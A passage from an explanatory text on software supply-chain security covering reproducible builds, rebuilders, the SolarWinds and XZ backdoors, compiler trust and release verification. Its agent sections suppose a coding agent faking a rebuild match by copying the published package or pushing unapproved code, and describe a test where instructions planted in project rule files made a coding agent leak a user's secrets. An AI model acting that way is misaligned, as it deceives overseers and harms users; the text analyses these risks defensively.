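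A measurement is just a digest, so it is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it. The surest way to find out is to rebuild the image from its source and get the same value. Kettle's developers publish their releases so that anyone can do this. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of systems that use protected hardware, found that such reproducible builds "remain the exception rather than the norm". Without them, users have to trust the supplier about what a measurement means.

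Hugenroth and colleagues also suggest a way to avoid depending on a single chip maker. The payment company could build the same revision on hardware from three vendors, for example Intel, AMD and Arm, and require identical results. An attacker who had compromised two vendors would still have to compromise the third, and the shops wouldn't have to decide which vendor to trust. But this works only if the build is reproducible, and one of the main reasons for using the hardware was to avoid the work of making builds reproducible.

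## Rebuilding the software independently and comparing the results

In 2020, SolarWinds customers installed updates to Orion, a suite of network management tools that many large companies and US government agencies used. The updates carried the company's valid signature but contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the customers' systems. The backdoor wasn't in the developers' source code, so nobody could have found it by reviewing that code.

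*SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security company that supported the investigation, describes how the source and the product came to differ. The intruders had planted a program on a build server, where it watched for builds of Orion. When a build started, the program replaced one source file with an altered copy, then restored the original afterward. It also avoided causing build errors, which would have led developers to investigate. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that SolarWinds dated the first intrusion to 4 September 2019, about 15 months before the attack became public.

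Signed provenance would probably have named the right revision, because the server had the right source until the build began. A second build would have been a better check. If another team had built the same revision on a machine the intruders hadn't reached, its copy of Orion would have lacked the backdoor, so the two copies would have had different digests.

That difference would have been a warning only if two honest builds gave the same digest. A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions always yield a bit-for-bit identical artifact. A rebuilder is an independent party that builds the same source on its own machines and publishes or compares the result. The rebuilder must be independent because the intruders could also have infected a second server inside SolarWinds' own network.

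### Making two builds agree

Even without tampering, two builds of the same code often differ, usually because they used different tools. Solarin and colleagues, whose rebuilding study also found the mismatched revisions in provenance, give the example of the Python package tidesurf. Its developers had built it with version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that translates Python into C. The package's files didn't specify a version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and generated different C code. The payment company can prevent this by listing an exact version and digest for the compiler, the retry library and everything else the build uses.

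Some variation remains even with identical tools:

| Source of variation | How it gets into the artifact | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The program or archive records when the build ran | Use one fixed time |
| File order | Computers may list the same folder's files in different orders | Sort the list first |
| Paths | Generated files include the name of the folder where the build ran | Build in a standard folder or remove the name |
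| Locale | Language and region settings change how names sort | Set the same locale everywhere |
| Parallelism | Tasks finish in a different order, or the build records the number of processor cores | Sort the results and fix the number of cores |
| Randomness | A tool invents a new identifier for each build | Compute the identifier from the inputs |

*reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) describes two tools developers can use to find such problems: reprotest, which repeats a build under deliberately changed conditions, and diffoscope, which opens archives layer by layer until it finds the exact difference.

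Suppose the payment service shows its build time on a status page, and the build writes that time into the image. The company builds version 1.8 on 3 November at 14:09, and a rebuilder repeats the build the next morning. With made-up digests, the results might look like this:

| Build | Time written into the image | Image digest |
|---|---|---|
| Company, using the clock | 3 November, 14:09 | c41d…7be2 |
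| Rebuilder, using the clock | 4 November, 09:30 | 7a06…e3f9 |
| Company, using a fixed time | 3 November, 14:05 | 2b8e…90d4 |
| Rebuilder, using a fixed time | 3 November, 14:05 | 2b8e…90d4 |

The first two digests don't match, although only the recorded time differs. The last two builds use the time of the approved revision, which is the same for everyone. Many build tools read this time from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which the Reproducible Builds project proposed.

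The company has to build with the fixed time before it publishes. If it publishes the first image, a rebuilder who uses the fixed time won't get c41d…7be2. The rebuilder could instead read 14:09 from the published image and build with that time. Solarin and colleagues do something similar when all the files in a package have the same date. Copying a date from the image under test is fairly safe, but copying anything that could contain code would defeat the test.

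### Identical bytes or equivalent contents

A rebuilder can also normalise two artifacts, removing differences considered harmless, before comparing them. Solarin and colleagues distinguish three grades of match. The strictest requires every byte to be the same. The next requires the same files with the same contents, but ignores archive details such as dates and compression. The loosest also ignores documentation and generated package descriptions, as long as the code is the same.

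The choice makes a large difference. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) used two existing tools to rebuild popular Python packages that contain no compiled code. Of the successful rebuilds, 15.4% with one tool and 19.1% with the other were byte-identical to the published package. They then applied their own normalising program to the rebuilds whose source code demonstrably matched the published package, and 60.2% and 78.9% of these were equivalent.

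With the second tool, a strict comparison would have flagged 4,777 of 5,908 rebuilds. Engineers who investigate thousands of harmless differences soon stop paying attention and could then miss a real attack. Normalising removes most of the false alarms.

But normalising gives up the simplicity of comparing two digests, which requires no judgement about which differences matter. Users now have to trust the normalising program and its rules, and an attacker can look for changes the rules ignore. Dietrich and White designed their rules to discard only information that doesn't affect behaviour, but they checked this by careful reading rather than by a machine-checked proof. They also had to stop attackers from imitating the program's internal labels, which could have made a malicious package appear equivalent to a harmless one.

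A normalised match also involves two different digests, one for the published image and one for the rebuilder's copy. The rebuilder has to sign a statement about the published image's digest, because a shop that downloaded that image can't match it to the digest of the copy.

### How much software can others reproduce?

The published share of packages that rebuild identically ranges from almost none to almost all, mainly because researchers measure different things. Some build a package twice and compare the two copies, while others compare their own build with the copy that users download. Only the second method can reveal tampering, and it is harder because the rebuilder has to recover the original tools and settings.

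Debian, a version of Linux, has worked on reproducibility for over a decade. Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems*, put its reproducibility rate at over 95% for ordinary PC processors. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* announced that its software now keeps a new package out of "testing", the branch that becomes the next release, if the package can't be reproduced. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. By this wording, a package that was already in testing and never reproducible may stay.

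In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) studied 17 snapshots, from 2017 to 2023, of Nixpkgs, the package collection of the Nix package manager. They ran 709,816 builds and compared the results with the files the project originally distributed. Over 99% could be rebuilt, and between 69% and 91% were identical to the originals, depending on the snapshot. An extended study, *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (2026), found that the share of identical results was 35% in the early years and 93% in 2024. Nix used the same basic design throughout, so the design alone can't explain the high recent rates.

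The rates also vary by programming language. In the 2025 study, over 98% of Perl packages were reproducible throughout, while Haskell's rate stayed near 60%. Python's rate was about 28% in December 2017, fell to 6% in June 2020 after an update to pip, Python's standard installer, and reached 98% in April 2023.

Debian and Nix build packages on their own machines and keep the build instructions. Registries such as npm and PyPI accept finished files from anywhere, so a rebuilder may have to guess how the developer built them. Benedetti and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing pairs of their own builds for 4,000 packages in each of six ecosystems. Almost all npm and Rust packages were reproducible, but almost none from PyPI, RubyGems or Maven were. Go packages point to source code, so there was no built package to compare.

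Solarin and colleagues compared rebuilds with the published files and found much lower rates for npm. The table covers packages without provenance and counts all three grades of match. The last column is the product of the first two rates.

| Registry | Rebuild produced a file to compare | Of those, file matched | Matched, out of all packages tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | about 65% |
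| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | about 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | about 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | about 27% |

Even these figures make the registries look better than they are, because the researchers left out packages with no link to a public repository. Those made up 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry.

Rebuilds matched more often for packages with provenance, but mostly because of how their developers work. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the information in the provenance, that information raised the share of matches by at most 3.6 percentage points. Provenance can identify the revision to build, but it usually leaves out some of the tools and steps needed.

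### Google's OSS Rebuild

Google runs a rebuilder for packages whose developers may never have thought about reproducibility. Suozzo (2025) explains in *Introducing OSS Rebuild* that the system works out how to build a package, builds it, normalises the result and compares it with the published file. If they match, it publishes signed provenance that includes the build instructions. A package released from a developer's laptop can therefore still have provenance that, according to Google, meets SLSA Build Level 3.

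That provenance describes Google's build. It shows that an isolated build from public source gave an equivalent package, which is what a shop needs to know. It doesn't show that the developer's laptop was secure, but a shop that trusts Google to do the rebuild doesn't have to trust the laptop.

Coverage is the main weakness. Google's *OSS Rebuild* rebuilds only the most popular packages for now, according to the project's own description. Solarin and colleagues ran it on 600 packages and it verified 26% of them, compared with 55% for their own tool, but half of the sample came from outside the set that OSS Rebuild supports. On the npm packages it supports, it verified 46% to their tool's 39%, because people had written special instructions for packages that transform their code heavily.

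### Why rebuilds fail and what it takes to fix them

Many rebuilds fail before producing anything to compare. One of the tools that Dietrich and White tested failed on 3,343 releases, and in 42% of these cases it couldn't find or reach the right source code. Missing tools and dependencies were another common cause.

When a rebuild finishes but doesn't match, the most common cause is a changed tool or dependency, which accounted for 47 of the 185 causes that Solarin and colleagues identified. Another 28 were files that the developers' release workflow had generated but the standard build commands had not. The researchers tried repeating the original workflow on 210 packages, but this improved the result for only five, and most of the workflows wouldn't run outside GitHub.

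Malka and colleagues looked for four common causes in the Nix packages that failed to match. Build dates appeared in 14.8% of the failures, and the four causes together explained 19.7%. The remaining 80% would need further investigation, often by a person reading the differences.

Many packages share the same tools, so developers can avoid the enormous work of fixing each package separately. Benedetti and colleagues found that changes to the settings or code of the standard packaging tools made nearly all the packages in their sample reproducible, without any work by individual developers. In Nixpkgs, one fix repaired 3,052 packages. Most fixes there weren't deliberate. Of the 100 that Malka and colleagues sampled, 93 didn't mention reproducibility, and 76 were routine updates.

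A build can also stop being reproducible over time. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) rebuilt 18,904 old versions of Android apps that had once passed a reproducibility test, to find out why some no longer passed. If the payment company wants rebuilders to check version 1.8 in five years, it should archive the tools and dependencies along with the source.

AI is starting to take over some of the work of figuring out how to build a project and why a rebuild doesn't match. Suozzo reports early experiments in which language models read a project's documentation and worked out how to build it, with little human help. Solarin and colleagues used a coding agent for most of their diagnoses, after two researchers had spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of 48 mismatches. The agent had to correct the likely cause in the rebuild and show that the match improved, and a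 second agent reviewed its conclusion.

Rebuilding a published package suits an agent well, because comparing digests clearly shows whether the build matches. But an agent told to produce a match could cheat by downloading the published package and presenting it as its own build. Even an honest agent might copy a troublesome file from the published package, along with any malicious code in that file. The agent should therefore only write the build instructions. A separate machine without access to the published package should run them, and a person or program should check that the instructions don't contain parts of the package.

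### What a match shows and when it misleads

If a rebuilder starts from the approved revision of the payment service and gets the same digest as the company, the company's build can't have added anything that the rebuilder's build didn't also add. Comparing the digests would expose a swapped source file, as at SolarWinds, or an image uploaded with a stolen token. It would also expose a poisoned cache like TanStack's because, as SLSA points out, a rebuilder on separate infrastructure doesn't share the original pipeline's cache.

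The rebuilder should take the revision's digest from the approval record. If it uses the revision listed in the build record instead, an agent can push unapproved code to main and start a release, and the rebuilt image will still match the released one. The match would confirm that the image came from that code, even though nobody had approved it.

A rebuild also can't reveal malicious code that is already in its inputs. Debian's rebuilds didn't catch the XZ backdoor because they started from the project's release archive, which contained a malicious file that wasn't in the repository. Similarly, if version 2.4 of the retry library is malicious, every rebuilder that uses it will produce the same malicious image.

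Watching the build as it runs may catch some of these cases. *Trust Nothing, Trace Everything*, a FOSDEM talk abstract on OSS Rebuild, criticises reproducible builds for treating the build as a black box that either matches or doesn't. OSS Rebuild therefore records what a build downloads and which files its programs read and write. If a build starts reading test files that earlier versions ignored, someone can investigate even though the digests match.

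### The compromised compiler

The hardest shared input to check is the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. A compiler is itself a program, and an earlier version of the same compiler usually builds it. Thompson described how a backdoor could survive in this cycle:

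1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source that inserts a backdoor whenever the compiler builds the login program.
2. The attacker adds a second rule that inserts both rules whenever the compiler builds a new version of itself.
3. The attacker builds the compiler once and then deletes both rules from its source.

The compiler's source is now clean, but the finished compiler still contains the rules and adds them to every new version it builds. Reading the source of the login program or the compiler does not reveal them.

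If the payment company and all its rebuilders download such a compiler, they will produce the same image with the same backdoor. Bit-for-bit reproducibility makes this more likely, because rebuilders need the same version of the compiler and the easiest way to get it is to download the same file. The Nixpkgs study, for instance, took every package's tools and dependencies from the project's own store of prebuilt files. Its matches show that building with those files reproduces the packages, but not that the files were clean.

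Such an attack would be difficult to maintain because the hidden rules would have to recognise the compiler and the login program even after years of changes, and a mistake could break builds and attract attention. This makes the attack less likely, but it doesn't help anyone check a particular compiler.

### Checking a compiler with another compiler

David A. Wheeler developed such a check, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Suppose the payment company uses compiler A and has its source code. It also needs an unrelated compiler, T, that can build A's source. The check has three steps:

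```
first  = A's source, built with T
second = A's source, built with first
compare second with A's source, built with A
```

The first result won't have the same bytes as compiler A, because T translates code differently, but it should behave as A's source specifies. If A also behaves that way, both should produce identical files when they build the same source. If A contains Thompson's hidden rules and T doesn't, the first result will be clean and will build a clean second result, which won't match the file that A produces.

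T can be slow, old or flawed, as long as it translates A's source correctly and doesn't contain a matching backdoor. The check also requires reproducibility, meaning that A must give the same output every time for the same input. A match shows that A corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to read that source to find out whether it is harmless.

Bootstrapping starts with a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte, instead of a large finished compiler. That program builds a slightly more capable one, and so on until the chain reaches a modern compiler. The package manager Guix has been able to start from a 357-byte program since 2023.

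Every later link in that chain is source code that people can read, though there is a great deal of it. The process also needs an operating system and a processor, either of which could be compromised. A company could combine the two methods by using a bootstrapped compiler as T.

Dietrich and White note that, with normalised comparison, a rebuilder can use a different packaging tool and still establish that two Python packages are equivalent, so users don't have to trust a single tool. This is much less practical for compiled programs, because two compilers usually produce different machine code throughout.

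### How many rebuilders are enough?

The payment company might tell shops to accept an image only if several rebuilders report the same digest. Requiring more matches makes an attack harder, but it also lets one broken rebuilder hold up a release.

Suppose there are three rebuilders. An attacker who has already altered the published image has a 1% chance of compromising each of them, and each has a 5% chance of being unable to report on an honest release. If these events are independent, the results are:

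| Rule | Chance that the altered image passes | Chance that an honest release is held up |
|---|---|---|
| All three must match | 1 in 1,000,000 | 14.3% |
| Any two must match | about 1 in 3,400 | 0.7% |

Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that all three rebuilders use the same compromised compiler and that it produces the altered image. The altered image then passes about once in 200 attempts, whether two or all three rebuilders must match. Adding a fourth rebuilder with the same compiler would hardly help. If all three must match, replacing one with a rebuilder that got its compiler another way would help much more. If only two must match, the other two could still approve the altered image.

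The figures are invented, but they show that the number of rebuilders matters less than what they share. Benedetti and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could compromise the build processes of Google, Microsoft and Amazon all at once. That assumption is reasonable for an attack on the companies' own systems, but much less reasonable if all three download the same compiler. Shops should therefore ask who runs each rebuilder, where it gets its tools and source, and who can change its instructions.

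They should also ask whether a coding agent can reach the rebuilder. If the payment company runs its own rebuilder and the agent can change both build platforms, the second build adds little protection against that agent. The company could give the rebuilder separate administrators and credentials, or ask an outside organisation to run it.

Running a rebuilder need not be expensive. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes a university's rebuilder for Arch Linux that works on a modest refurbished PC. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) presents a system of the same name that lets Nix users share the work. Each participant's computer signs a report that links the build instructions to the digest of the result. An experimental version had collected over 150,000 reports. One central server gathers them. A dishonest operator could hide a report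 but couldn't forge one without the participant's key.

Users benefit only if somebody acts on the results. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) found very few independent rebuilders and no package manager or app store that used their results to warn people. Under its new rule, Debian acts on rebuild results before a release, which protects users who have never heard of reproducible builds. But the rule doesn't require each user's computer to check the results from several outside rebuilders.

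### Software with secret source code

Outsiders couldn't have rebuilt Orion because SolarWinds didn't publish its source. The company could have rebuilt Orion itself on a separately managed system, which might have exposed the attack. Customers would still have had to trust the company to compare the builds honestly and report any mismatch.

A vendor can offer better evidence by giving its source and tools to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor builds each release and signs a statement containing the digest of the published file. Customers then rely on the auditor as well as the vendor, and two auditors with separate systems would be better than one. This costs more than inviting volunteers to rebuild open-source code, and the auditors have to protect the source from theft.

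If the vendor's signature is inside the product file, auditors can't reproduce it because they don't have the private key. They have to remove it before comparing the rest of the file, and check the signature separately.

If the payment company won't show its code to anyone, it can use the hardware-protected builds that Hugenroth and colleagues designed. These can link a secret revision to the finished image without revealing the code. But if the hardware protection failed, shops would have no second build to compare with the image.

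## Code that enters without being reviewed

The reviewer of the payment service read 40 lines of code and one new dependency entry. The build then brought in the retry library, the packages it needs, a compiler and the operating system files inside the container image, so most of the code the shops run may never have appeared in the diff. Comparing independent builds doesn't expose a problem in any of these additions, because an honest rebuilder uses the same ones.

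### What one entry brings in

Packages that a project lists itself are its direct dependencies. Those packages need others, called indirect dependencies, which the package manager (the tool that downloads them) adds automatically. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, counted both kinds for 50 popular projects in each of ten programming ecosystems. The averages for five of them were:

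| Ecosystem | Direct | Indirect | Indirect for each direct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (Java) | 5.4 | 74.9 | 24.7 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 30.9 | 52.8 | 4.3 |
| Go | 7.7 | 27.3 | 4.5 |
| PyPI (Python) | 4.2 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| crates.io (Rust) | 13.7 | 15.1 | 1.0 |

The last column averages the ratios of individual projects, so a few projects with short lists and very large trees raise it. The npm counts also include tools that only developers use, so the npm and Maven rows aren't strictly comparable.

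In Arafat's example of a typical Java project, eight entries grow to 127 packages, and one entry for a web framework brings in 47 of them. A retry library would probably bring in far fewer, but the reviewer sees one line in either case.

Published counts vary widely with the method. *PyPitfall* (2025) gives an average of 129.6 indirect dependencies for Python packages, about 20 times Arafat's figure. It covers 378,573 packages, compared with Arafat's 50 popular ones, and it counts a package each time it appears in the tree. A count without repeats is more useful for estimating how much code there is to read.

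### Lock files

A lock file settles before the review which 2.x release of the retry library the build will use. As Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*, explain, the package manager works out a full set of compatible versions once and writes it to a file, and later builds fetch exactly those versions. In npm's format, each entry also has a download address and a digest. With plain names, the entry for the retry library might look like this:

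```json
"retry-library": {
  "version": "2.4",
  "resolved": "address of the file on the registry",
  "integrity": "sha256-90ab…16d4",
  "dependencies": { "timer-library": "1.7 or later" }
}
```

The timer library has its own entry and digest in the lock file. If the lock file is part of the approved revision, the revision's digest indirectly covers every package the file lists. A malicious version 2.5 that appears an hour after the review then stays out of the build, and a replaced copy of 2.4 makes the build fail. The company has to set its build to use the lock file as written, because some commands update it instead. The company may also have to create the file itself, since Arafat lists Maven, PyPI and .NET's NuGet as ecosystems without one by default.

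Pinning a dependency by digest fixes which bytes arrive, but it doesn't show that anybody has read them. Gamage and colleagues interviewed 15 developers, who generally trusted lock files but said the files are hard to read and delay updates. A delayed update can leave a known flaw in place. When the update does come, the reviewer sees one random-looking string replace another.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

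Many Linux systems use XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how somebody using the name Jia Tan gained control of the project. Jia Tan sent a harmless patch in October 2021, and a month later sent another that fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. In 2022, two other accounts, probably fakes, began complaining that the project was too slow and needed a new maintainer. Lasse Collin, who ran it as an unpaid hobby, had already said that he had little capacity to work on it. Jia Tan could add code directly by the end of that year and published their first release in March 2023.

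The attack itself began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan added test files containing a hidden backdoor to the repository. A compression project needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, and XZ's documentation had long explained that many of its test files had no readable source. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, notes that no test in the new version used the files Jia Tan had added.

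The test files did nothing on their own. A day later Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release archive, a single file with everything needed to build the software. The archive contained a build script that was not in the repository. When a Linux distribution built its package from the archive, the script checked that it was running on a suitable system, extracted the backdoor from the test files and inserted it into XZ's library.

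The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it to work with systemd, which manages a computer's services. That modification added systemd's library to OpenSSH, and systemd's library used XZ's library. The backdoor therefore reached OpenSSH as a dependency of a dependency. It would have let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

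Freund, a database developer, noticed that logins on test machines used a lot of processor time and took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March, 34 days after the release. Most distributions that had adopted the new versions included them only in pre-release editions.

Of the five matches, the source match failed because the distributions built from files that differed from the repository. Checking the archive's signature didn't reveal this, since Jia Tan was a real maintainer and had signed it. Provenance from Debian's build machines would have correctly recorded the archive they used. The review match was also weak, because Jia Tan could merge the test files without anyone else's approval, and a second reviewer would have seen only binary data.

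### Comparing the archive with the repository

Comparing the release archive with the git repository would have turned up the extra script, along with many innocent files. C projects often add generated configuration files to a release so that users need fewer tools to build it, and Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* found many of them in a later XZ archive. The malicious script was an altered copy of a standard one, so its name wouldn't have stood out. The comparison would have missed the test files because they were the same in both places. As a message on the Debian mailing list (2024) noted, the backdoor was in a git commit, and only the code to extract and install it was unique to the archive.

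*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes building the software from both sources and comparing the finished libraries, so that harmless extra files no longer matter. When Malka tried this on the backdoored version, the two libraries were identical, because the script installed the backdoor only in builds of Debian or RPM packages and NixOS uses a different package format. After Malka imitated one of those conditions, the library from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger. The method therefore works only under the conditions the attacker targeted, which Debian's own build machines would have met.

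Distributions can also avoid the archive and build straight from the repository, as Arch Linux did with XZ from 28 March. This was uncommon at the time. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on and found only 10 that used the archive the hosting platform generates automatically from the repository.

In the Debian mailing list thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), one developer objected that the attacker would have put the script in the repository as well. Another replied that more developers build and test from the repository, so somebody might have noticed. The objection is sound because Jia Tan controlled both the archive and the repository, but committing the script would have put it in the project's public history, where a diff would show it. PostgreSQL makes its release archives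 reproducible, so anyone can regenerate one from the repository and compare digests. Users keep the convenience of an archive without having to trust whoever made it, but each project has to do the work itself.

Other attackers have altered releases without touching a repository. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes how intruders broke into the download servers of two file-transfer programs, vsFTPd and ProFTPD, in 2010 and 2011 and distributed backdoored releases for several days. Comparing the releases with clean source would have exposed both backdoors.

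### Whether agents check before they install

Inspecting an archive takes an expert, but a program can quickly check a signature or an attestation. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) tested whether coding agents run these checks, following a plan registered in full beforehand. The experiment used nine versions of each of six open-source projects from supercomputing and quantum computing. One version was unmodified, and the others contained a signed release, a build attestation, a list of components or a statement of the project's official channels, alone or combined. In some versions the wrong identity had signed, as in a forged release, and one version reproduced contradictions in the project's own descriptions.

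In each trial, an agent received one version and had to install the software. The main study tested three models, and a smaller set of trials tested three others that were more capable. Half of the main trials used a harness (the program that runs a model's commands) that asked for approval before each command, and a script always granted it. Shan scored the trials from logs of the files the agents opened and the commands they ran, and ignored what the agents claimed to have done.

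| Model | Trials | Opened a record before deciding | Verified a signature or attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

No agent verified anything, so valid signatures and wrong ones had the same effect. Asking for approval didn't help either. Of the nine Sonnet cases, three occurred in the harness that asked for approval and six in the one that didn't.

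The agents had no network connection, so they couldn't consult Sigstore's public log. They installed from a local copy instead of a registry, and most installations failed because other packages were unavailable. Shan used one fixed prompt for each harness, so the study can't show what agents do when a user tells them to verify. It does show that a project can't count on agents to look at the project's attestations unprompted.

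In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), Bagmar and Saraf studied installation attacks rather than defensive records. With the same model and attack, changing the harness cut detection from 10 out of 10 runs to 9 out of 30. Both papers conclude that the harness should have built-in checks that run before an install command does. Bagmar and Saraf want it to check a package's name, source and version, while Shan wants it to check signatures and attestations. For the payment company, this is a better investment than a more expensive model, since Claude Fable 5 cost about a dollar per trial in Shan's study and opened none of the records.

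Agents also do somewhat worse than people at choosing package versions. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for humans. A fixed version was already available for about 87% of these agent choices. The agents may have had different tasks from the humans, so the gap can't be attributed to skill alone. Tests wouldn't catch such a choice, because a vulnerable library usually works normally.

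Agents rarely add new dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests by agents added one, and that agents specified a version in 75% of those cases. At that rate, a company could have a person closely review every pull request that adds a dependency.

### Package names that nobody owns

Models still invent package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) puts the rate at 3.6–5.0% for frontier models released in 2026, which is hardly better than the 5% Tibrewala gave for GPT-4, though the tests may not be comparable. Even the model with the lowest rate produced 605 different invented names over 39,969 prompts. People have since registered packages under some of the invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

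Checking that a package exists doesn't stop an attacker who has registered its name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 of the 823 package names they produced. About half of the flagged names didn't exist on PyPI, and the rest existed but had suspicious descriptions. One of these was "pil", which a model may confuse with the real image library Pillow. The existing packages aren't necessarily malicious, but an existence check would let all of them through.

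An invented name can also spread from one agent to others. *Agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands*, by the security company Aikido, describes how the made-up package name react-codeshift spread to 237 repositories through skills, which are instruction files that teach an agent a task. Aikido registered the name before an attacker could and recorded real attempts to download the package.

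The wrong name may even come from a company's own documentation. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site for AI systems. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) analysed 584,107 of them. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Israeli researchers scanned 8,265 such files on the sites of large companies and defence contractors, and found that 120 named packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

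The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted it within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Records of which program started each installation pointed to agents including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Nobody had planted a malicious instruction, so a prompt injection filter would have found nothing. Restricting installations to a list of packages the company had already accepted would have stopped them.

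### Build tools and agent instructions

The payment service's build uses tools that never become part of the program. It runs in an image that contains the compiler, and it calls ready-made steps maintained by other people, which GitHub calls actions. Any of these can alter the built program, and a compromised compiler can do so without leaving a trace in any source code. The company can pin the images and actions by digest, as it can with packages. If it refers to an action's main branch instead, each build runs whatever is on that branch at the time.

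The agent has inputs as well. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026) describes what an add-on for Anthropic's coding agent can contain:

| Part of a plug-in | What it does | Why review may miss a change |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | Runs commands automatically when a session starts | The user doesn't start it and may not notice it |
| Script | Runs ordinary code with all the user's permissions | A theft of credentials can look like routine logging |
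| Connection to an outside server | Gives the model extra tools | The server's owner can change its answers without changing the plug-in |
| Skill | Adds written instructions to the model's context | Code scanners can't judge ordinary prose |

According to Kapner, the marketplace offers no way to pin a plug-in by digest, so a user who reinstalls one gets whatever is on its main branch that day. Kapner suggests pointing users to a fixed release instead. Red Hat sells signing and supply-chain products, but this advice doesn't require them.

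Kapner also describes Pluto Security's test of Hookify, a plug-in from Anthropic's official marketplace that reads rule files from the project an agent is working on. The researchers planted five sets of instructions that looked like ordinary project conventions, and all five made Claude Opus 4.6 leak secrets from the user's machine. Anthropic replied that the plug-in worked as designed because the user had chosen to trust the project's folder. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that one criminal group's malware uses the same route, adding or changing files in the hidden folders where coding assistants keep their project settings.

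If the agent only writes code, a reviewer can judge the result in the diff, whatever instructions the agent followed. The diff doesn't show what else the agent did during the session, such as reading a password. If the company lets an agent work inside the build, for example to repair a failing step, the agent's instructions and model become build inputs, like the compiler. Build provenance could list the instruction files by digest, but SLSA doesn't guarantee a complete list of inputs. The company can keep the instructions in the repository and require the same review for them as for code. The revision's digest then covers the instructions, but not the web pages the agent reads or the servers it contacts.

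### What an inventory adds

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of an artifact's components. Shan notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires one, but found that none of the 30 research projects in an earlier sample published one.

An SBOM is most useful once somebody has discovered a problem. On 29 March 2024, a company with an SBOM for each of its systems could have searched the SBOMs for XZ 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 and found the affected machines quickly. A day earlier, the same SBOMs would have shown an ordinary compression library with a valid version number. An SBOM made from the lock file also leaves out anything a script downloaded during the build.

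SLSA grades each artifact separately, so a verifier who wants evidence about the retry library has to ask for that library's own provenance, then do the same for the timer library, and will often find none. Provenance can be valuable when it exists. If XZ had accepted only archives that a build platform generated from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to commit the script instead of adding it by hand, and at Source Level 4 a second trusted person would have had to approve it.

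These records don't show whether the payment company should use the retry library at all. Retrying a failed charge may take only a few dozen lines, which the agent could write itself. The reviewer would then see all of that code, although a widely used library may have had more testing. For something like encryption, a well-known library is almost certainly safer than new code from an agent.

The company also has to decide how long to wait before it adopts a new release. A one-day wait would have kept out the TanStack malware, which a researcher reported almost immediately. The XZ backdoor went unnoticed for more than a month. A company that waited that long for every update would be exposed in the meantime to the flaws those updates fix.

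## Checking the records before release and installation

A shop that installs version 1.8 of the payment service without checking its records is no safer than a shop whose software came with no records. An attestation can block an attack only if a program compares it with what the shop expects and refuses the image when the two disagree. These expectations are the shop's verification policy, and the program is called a gate.

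### The checks and their order

Suppose a shop's server has requested version 1.8 from the registry. In plain words, the shop's policy might read:

```
builder      hosted-build-platform, signing with its own identity
repository   payment-service, permanent number 48213
branch       main
workflow     release.yml
parameters   no others
approval     two trusted people, for the same revision
```

The server could apply the policy in five steps:

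1. Compute the digest of the image that arrived.
2. Find the provenance for that digest, verify its signature, and confirm that the policy accepts this signer for this builder.
3. Compare the builder, repository, branch, workflow and parameters in the provenance with the policy.
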